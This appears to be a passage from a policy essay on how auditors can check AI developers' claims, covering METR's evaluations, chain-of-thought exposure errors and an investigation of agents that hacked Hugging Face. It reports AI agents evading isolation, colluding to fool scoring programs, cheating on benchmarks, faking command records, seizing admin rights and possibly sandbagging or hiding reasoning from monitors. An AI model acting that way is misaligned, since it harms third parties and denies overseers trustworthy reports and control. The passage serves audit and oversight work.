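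Compute accounting could expose a hidden pretraining run but probably not hidden fine-tuning. Suppose a developer used 10 million GPU-hours and the auditor can account for 99% of them. The remaining 100,000 are enough for 2,000 fine-tuning runs of 50 GPU-hours each. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, each run would cost $100. Maiwald and colleagues estimated about the same cost for the fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues used to try to undo a data filter.

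A developer could also save a forbidden manual under the name of a permitted textbook, and every proof of training would still be valid. The developer could also hide data in the training code, which is why Liu and Sharma limit the code's length. An auditor who can read the dataset can search it, though any content search misses some things. If the data must stay private, a trusted AI system could read it and release only a verdict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that AI systems could do this sort of confidential work within one to four years, but warns that the most capable models may not be trustworthy and that all of them need better protection against jailbreaks. A dishonest developer could plant text in the dataset to mislead the system, so the auditor should test the system on positive controls that include such text before relying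 on its verdict.

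## Developers' statements, internal records and auditors' access

An auditor usually has to ask a developer how it trained a model, because zero-knowledge proofs are still far too slow to verify a frontier training run. The developer may give a false answer because it is lying or because it doesn't know the truth.

Suppose an auditor asks whether Model M's training contained a certain error, and the developer says no. Let *u* be the probability that a developer with the error hasn't noticed it, and *d* the probability that a developer who has noticed it denies it. If developers without the error always say no, the likelihood ratio of a "no" is

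*u* + (1 − *u*)*d*

With invented values of 50% for *u* and 20% for *d*, the ratio is 0.6, so the answer cuts the odds of the error by a factor of 1.7. If the threat of a fine lowers *d* to 2%, the factor rises only to 2.0. If the developer instead searches its logs well enough to lower *u* to 5%, the factor is 4.2. With both changes, the factor is about 14.

### The assurance checklist for GPT-5

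METR, a research nonprofit that tests models for catastrophic risks, spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. According to OpenAI's system card, METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, replicate itself outside human control, or strategically mislead researchers about its abilities.

METR's tests partly supported this. GPT-5 completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 15 minutes, and METR was confident that real limits kept it from ever completing at least seven tasks. An automated monitor checked 789 runs, including the model's reasoning, and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. People who read the reasoning saw that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach accordingly.

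If the monitor never missed and the runs were independent, 789 clean runs would put an upper bound of 0.38% on the share of runs with sandbagging. If the model revealed its sandbagging in writing only one time in ten, the bound would be 3.8%. If training had taught the model never to write about sandbagging, there would be no bound. METR couldn't tell from the transcripts which of these was true, because that depended on how OpenAI had trained the model.

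METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer. The system card summarises six of the answers:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training had not encouraged GPT-5 to hide information or otherwise make the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. |
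| GPT-5 was not a large jump in the ability to sandbag or sabotage research | The measured capabilities fitted the trend, given the increase in training compute. OpenAI had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume. |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. It knew of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance. |

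METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that the answers made METR more confident that the capability and monitoring results were not misleading. METR partly checked the assertion about the trend with its own measurements, which put GPT-5's score close to the one predicted from earlier models. The other five assertions are about OpenAI's training or what its staff knew, which nobody can confirm by testing the model. The system card states that METR requested and reviewed background information, but mentions no inspection of training records.

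The published summary also omits the exact wording of the checklist. Sato, who works at METR, wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted details and "specific language" from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that no redaction affected METR's conclusions or tone. That may well be right, but the wording matters to anyone else who wants to rely on the answers, because "no direct training pressure" does not rule out indirect pressure and "no known evidence" can be true if nobody looked for any.

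### The 2026 questionnaires

In early 2026, METR ran a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge.

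OpenAI updated its answers to key claims in the pilot's questionnaire when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR needed more help from OpenAI this time because its main test, which estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, no longer gave a reliable result. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion may be correct, but METR had no reliable measurement of its own to check OpenAI's scores against.

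METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and both sides understood the review to be about confidentiality. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A favorable finding is weaker evidence when the developer could have blocked an unfavorable one, even if the developer has never used that right.

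An auditor can also review a developer's argument instead of testing a model. METR (2026) did this for the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models automating research. It published an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised another if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. Other auditors should do the same, because otherwise a developer can cite a favourable review to support wording the reviewer never saw.

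### When the developer doesn't know

In reinforcement learning, if the reward program that scores each attempt (or episode) sees the chain of thought as well as the result, training can teach the model to stop writing down thoughts that lower its score. The model may still have those thoughts, so a monitor that reads its reasoning becomes less sensitive. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases at Anthropic:

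- Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's chains of thought to scoring, apparently because it had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood credits METR and Anthropic with clearing up the confusion.
- A technical error exposed the chains of thought in less than 0.01% of Claude Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.
- Another technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

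Before Anthropic found the 8% error, it could in good faith have given an auditor a false answer about exposure. OpenAI has also disclosed that it accidentally graded chains of thought, although Redwood praises the company in its post for seemingly preventing this, so outsiders' impressions are a poor substitute for records.

Redwood argues that someone who read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward program received would probably have found the 8% error. Even 36 random episodes would include an exposed one with 95% probability. The reading might take an afternoon, but the auditor needs several things first:

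1. **A complete list of episodes to draw from.** A reader's comment on Redwood's post quotes a statement that the error occurred only in computer-use tasks, office tasks and a small set of STEM tasks. An auditor who received only coding episodes would never have found it.
2. **A log of what the reward program actually received.** Design documents and settings show only what the engineers intended.
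3. **A reader who knows what counts as an error.** Redwood suspects that miscommunication about this may have contributed to the problem.
4. **Evidence that the logs are genuine.** Without cryptographic logs made during training, the auditor has to trust that nobody edited them.

If all 36 episodes are clean, the 95% upper bound on the exposure rate is about 8%. An error affecting 1 episode in 10,000 would take about 30,000 random samples to find. If an auditor knew that every exposed episode fell in the last 1% of training, 299 samples from that part would be enough, because 1 in 100 episodes there would be affected.

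Redwood also suggests an automated test. The developer takes random episodes, changes only the chain of thought, runs the reward program again and checks whether the score changes. The test can cover far more episodes than a person could read, though random variation in the scores could hide a small effect. Redwood estimates that building a fairly reliable process to catch such errors before training would take a couple of person-weeks, so the effort required is not a good excuse for leaving it out.

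A log with no accidental exposures would support only the narrow claim that the reward program never saw the model's chain of thought. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that the accidental exposures are not the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He suspects that Anthropic's models don't sharply separate their thinking from their answers, so training on the answers also shapes the thinking. If he is right, a model's reasoning could be hard to monitor even if the reward program never saw it. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on monitoring the models' reasoning.

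### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages and began working together on ways to fool the scoring program. About 1,200 agents used their main message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), one of the main takeaways from OpenAI's account is that the company was unaware of the hack.

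OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and answered seven agreed questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What happened, and in what order?
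4. How did the agents reason?
5. Did they conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. METR took no payment, but it used free model access worth about $400,000. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data but couldn't retrieve it themselves from OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

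#### Checking whether the records were complete

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a selection can show what some agents did but can't rule out other behavior by the rest. The investigators asked for more, and on the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for use of the main message board. The extra transcripts corrected at least one misunderstanding. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a joint project, but it was part of an agent's name.

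To check the larger set, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

Other auditors can use the same test. If a developer supplies a list of training runs, for example, the auditor can pick random jobs from the computing cluster's billing records and check that each one appears on the list. The test works best when different systems or people produce the two records, and it can't reveal anything missing from both.

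#### What the investigators could not exclude

The agents under investigation could also alter some of the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands. All the cases METR found were small and obvious, but its automated search missed some tampering that the investigators already knew about. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the board, but can't rule it out. It also can't rule out that agents edited their transcripts afterwards, or that a few agents from other models took part.

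The three investigators could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the attackers were copies of the same model. Sol made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent's deceptive code submission without making clear that it was malicious. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Having another developer's model read a random sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had allowed it.

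The investigators' scope did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked. It also did not include whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone else. Their report is strong evidence about what many agents did to Hugging Face, but it can't support a claim that there were no other victims.

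There is another gap in the investigators' evidence, from before the attack. OpenAI says agents first gained administrator access to the shared software on 26 June. OpenAI wiped that system on 6 July, and it attested that no critical steps took place between those dates. The investigators saw one transcript from before the wipe, so this negative claim depends almost entirely on OpenAI's word.

METR acknowledges a conflict of interest. It knew that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called for auditors to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, required by law if necessary.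 Compulsory access would remove auditors' need to stay on good terms with the developer.

### Which levels of assurance assume honesty?

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the developer.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | Can it detect deliberate deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, written statements about training | Less likely than honest errors |
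| 2. Moderate | Months or longer | Some access to internals, samples of training logs and data, interviews across the company | Less likely than honest errors |
| 3. High | Years | White-box access to all models, detailed logs, authority to examine any area of concern | Aims to |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Yes, if it is significant |

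Audits at levels 1 and 2 largely rely on the developer's honesty. They can find mistakes, but a developer that tries to deceive the auditor has a good chance of succeeding. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, because levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 roughly fits level 1. The check of 36 reward logs would need level 2, the lowest level at which auditors get samples of training logs. Even with that access, the check would miss a forgery. The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit any level well. It was shorter than a typical level 1 audit, but the investigators saw raw chains of thought and interviewed staff.

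Brundage and colleagues also warn about "portfolio blindness", which means auditing a company's best-known model while a riskier one runs elsewhere. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, about 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol only weeks earlier, but no conclusion about Sol could have covered the other model. Auditing a negative claim about a company therefore requires a list of all its models, including those that only its staff can use.

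### Can more testing replace access?

Developers often resist giving auditors deep access because it could expose trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far auditors could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. For each task, they varied the number of queries, the size of the probe, and how much of the model's internal activity the probe received.

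The first task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was large enough, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference in treatment shows up in the classifier's outputs, which anyone can collect.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect this. When the probe had only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, its AUC stayed at about 0.5, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries or amount of computing power. Adding the classifier's raw score raised the average AUC by 0.08. Adding the last internal layer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the first internal layer, closest to the input, raised it by another 0.05.

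The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe trained on 3,000 replies without access to the models' internal activity reached an AUC of 0.90. A probe with access to one internal layer reached 0.92 when trained on 100 replies and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. In these tests, the models had been instructed to lie. On other kinds of lie, the average AUC with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra training data often lowered it.

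The second result matters most for negative claims because it suggests that an auditor who sees only outputs can't make up for a developer's dishonesty by testing more. But those classifiers took just five numbers as input, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown. The drop on unfamiliar kinds of lie is another reason to choose positive controls that resemble the target. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data or logs, which an auditor would need to check most claims about how a developer trained a model.

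Members of the public have no special access. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether anyone could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, using only the information released with them. Only 21% were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests, and lack of access to the evaluation conditions. Developers could fix the first two by writing more precisely, often without revealing anything sensitive. The other claims may still be true. The sample also includes claims about performance and reliability, so the verifiable share of negative claims alone could be quite different.

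### Interviews and whistleblowers

Interviews help an auditor learn which records exist and whether written answers match what people do. At OpenAI, researchers explained to METR's team how the company had assembled the datasets. Several also said that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. This was useful because the agreed questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

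Interviews could also uncover a confusion like the one over Opus 4. An auditor could ask several engineers separately whether the reward program is supposed to receive the chain of thought, and compare their answers. The auditor should choose whom to interview and include the people who wrote the code, since their managers may know only what the code was meant to do.

Whistleblowers matter most when a developer is lying, and they can't help with an error that nobody has noticed. If 20 employees would know about a concealed dataset, and each would have an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is 64%. If nobody does, the odds of concealment fall by a factor of 2.8. If only three employees would know, silence lowers the odds by a factor of just 1.2. Employees may also share a reason to stay silent, such as fear of losing their jobs, which would make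 their silence weaker evidence. Legal protection and a safe way to report make silence more informative because they raise each person's chance of speaking up.

### Legal duties

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it discourages lies more than carelessness. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who work on such risks and report serious dangers. The prohibition wouldn't cover a false claim that a benchmark was absent from the training data, unless that claim bore on catastrophic risk.

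The EU's AI Act gives developers more reason to check their claims. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models for refusing access for an evaluation, or for answering its formal requests with incorrect or misleading information, even if they were only negligent. Auditors could put a similar duty in their contracts by requiring the developer to state what it searched before answering and to correct any answer that turns out to be wrong.

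SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", a category that centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under the law. The absence of a report is therefore weak evidence that a developer has had no serious incident.

New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of very large online platforms. Neither law requires a developer to let anyone check a claim that its model can't help build a weapon. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require audits of frontier AI companies.

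Even a legal duty to provide evidence may not give an auditor the means to check it. Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that 21 laws, guidelines and other policies implicitly assume with the access that independent evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. In none of their seven main cases was the available access enough for every kind of claim. They rate SB 53 among the worst, because it calls for evidence about catastrophic capabilities that would take deeper access than evaluators usually get. They note that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party safety determinations, but the governor vetoed it. (They also write that SB 53 dropped civil penalties, which is wrong.)

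The ratings involve much judgement and leave out one-off arrangements. METR's 2026 pilot shows that some developers will now give outsiders more access than the earlier agreements did. But this access is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can refuse it.
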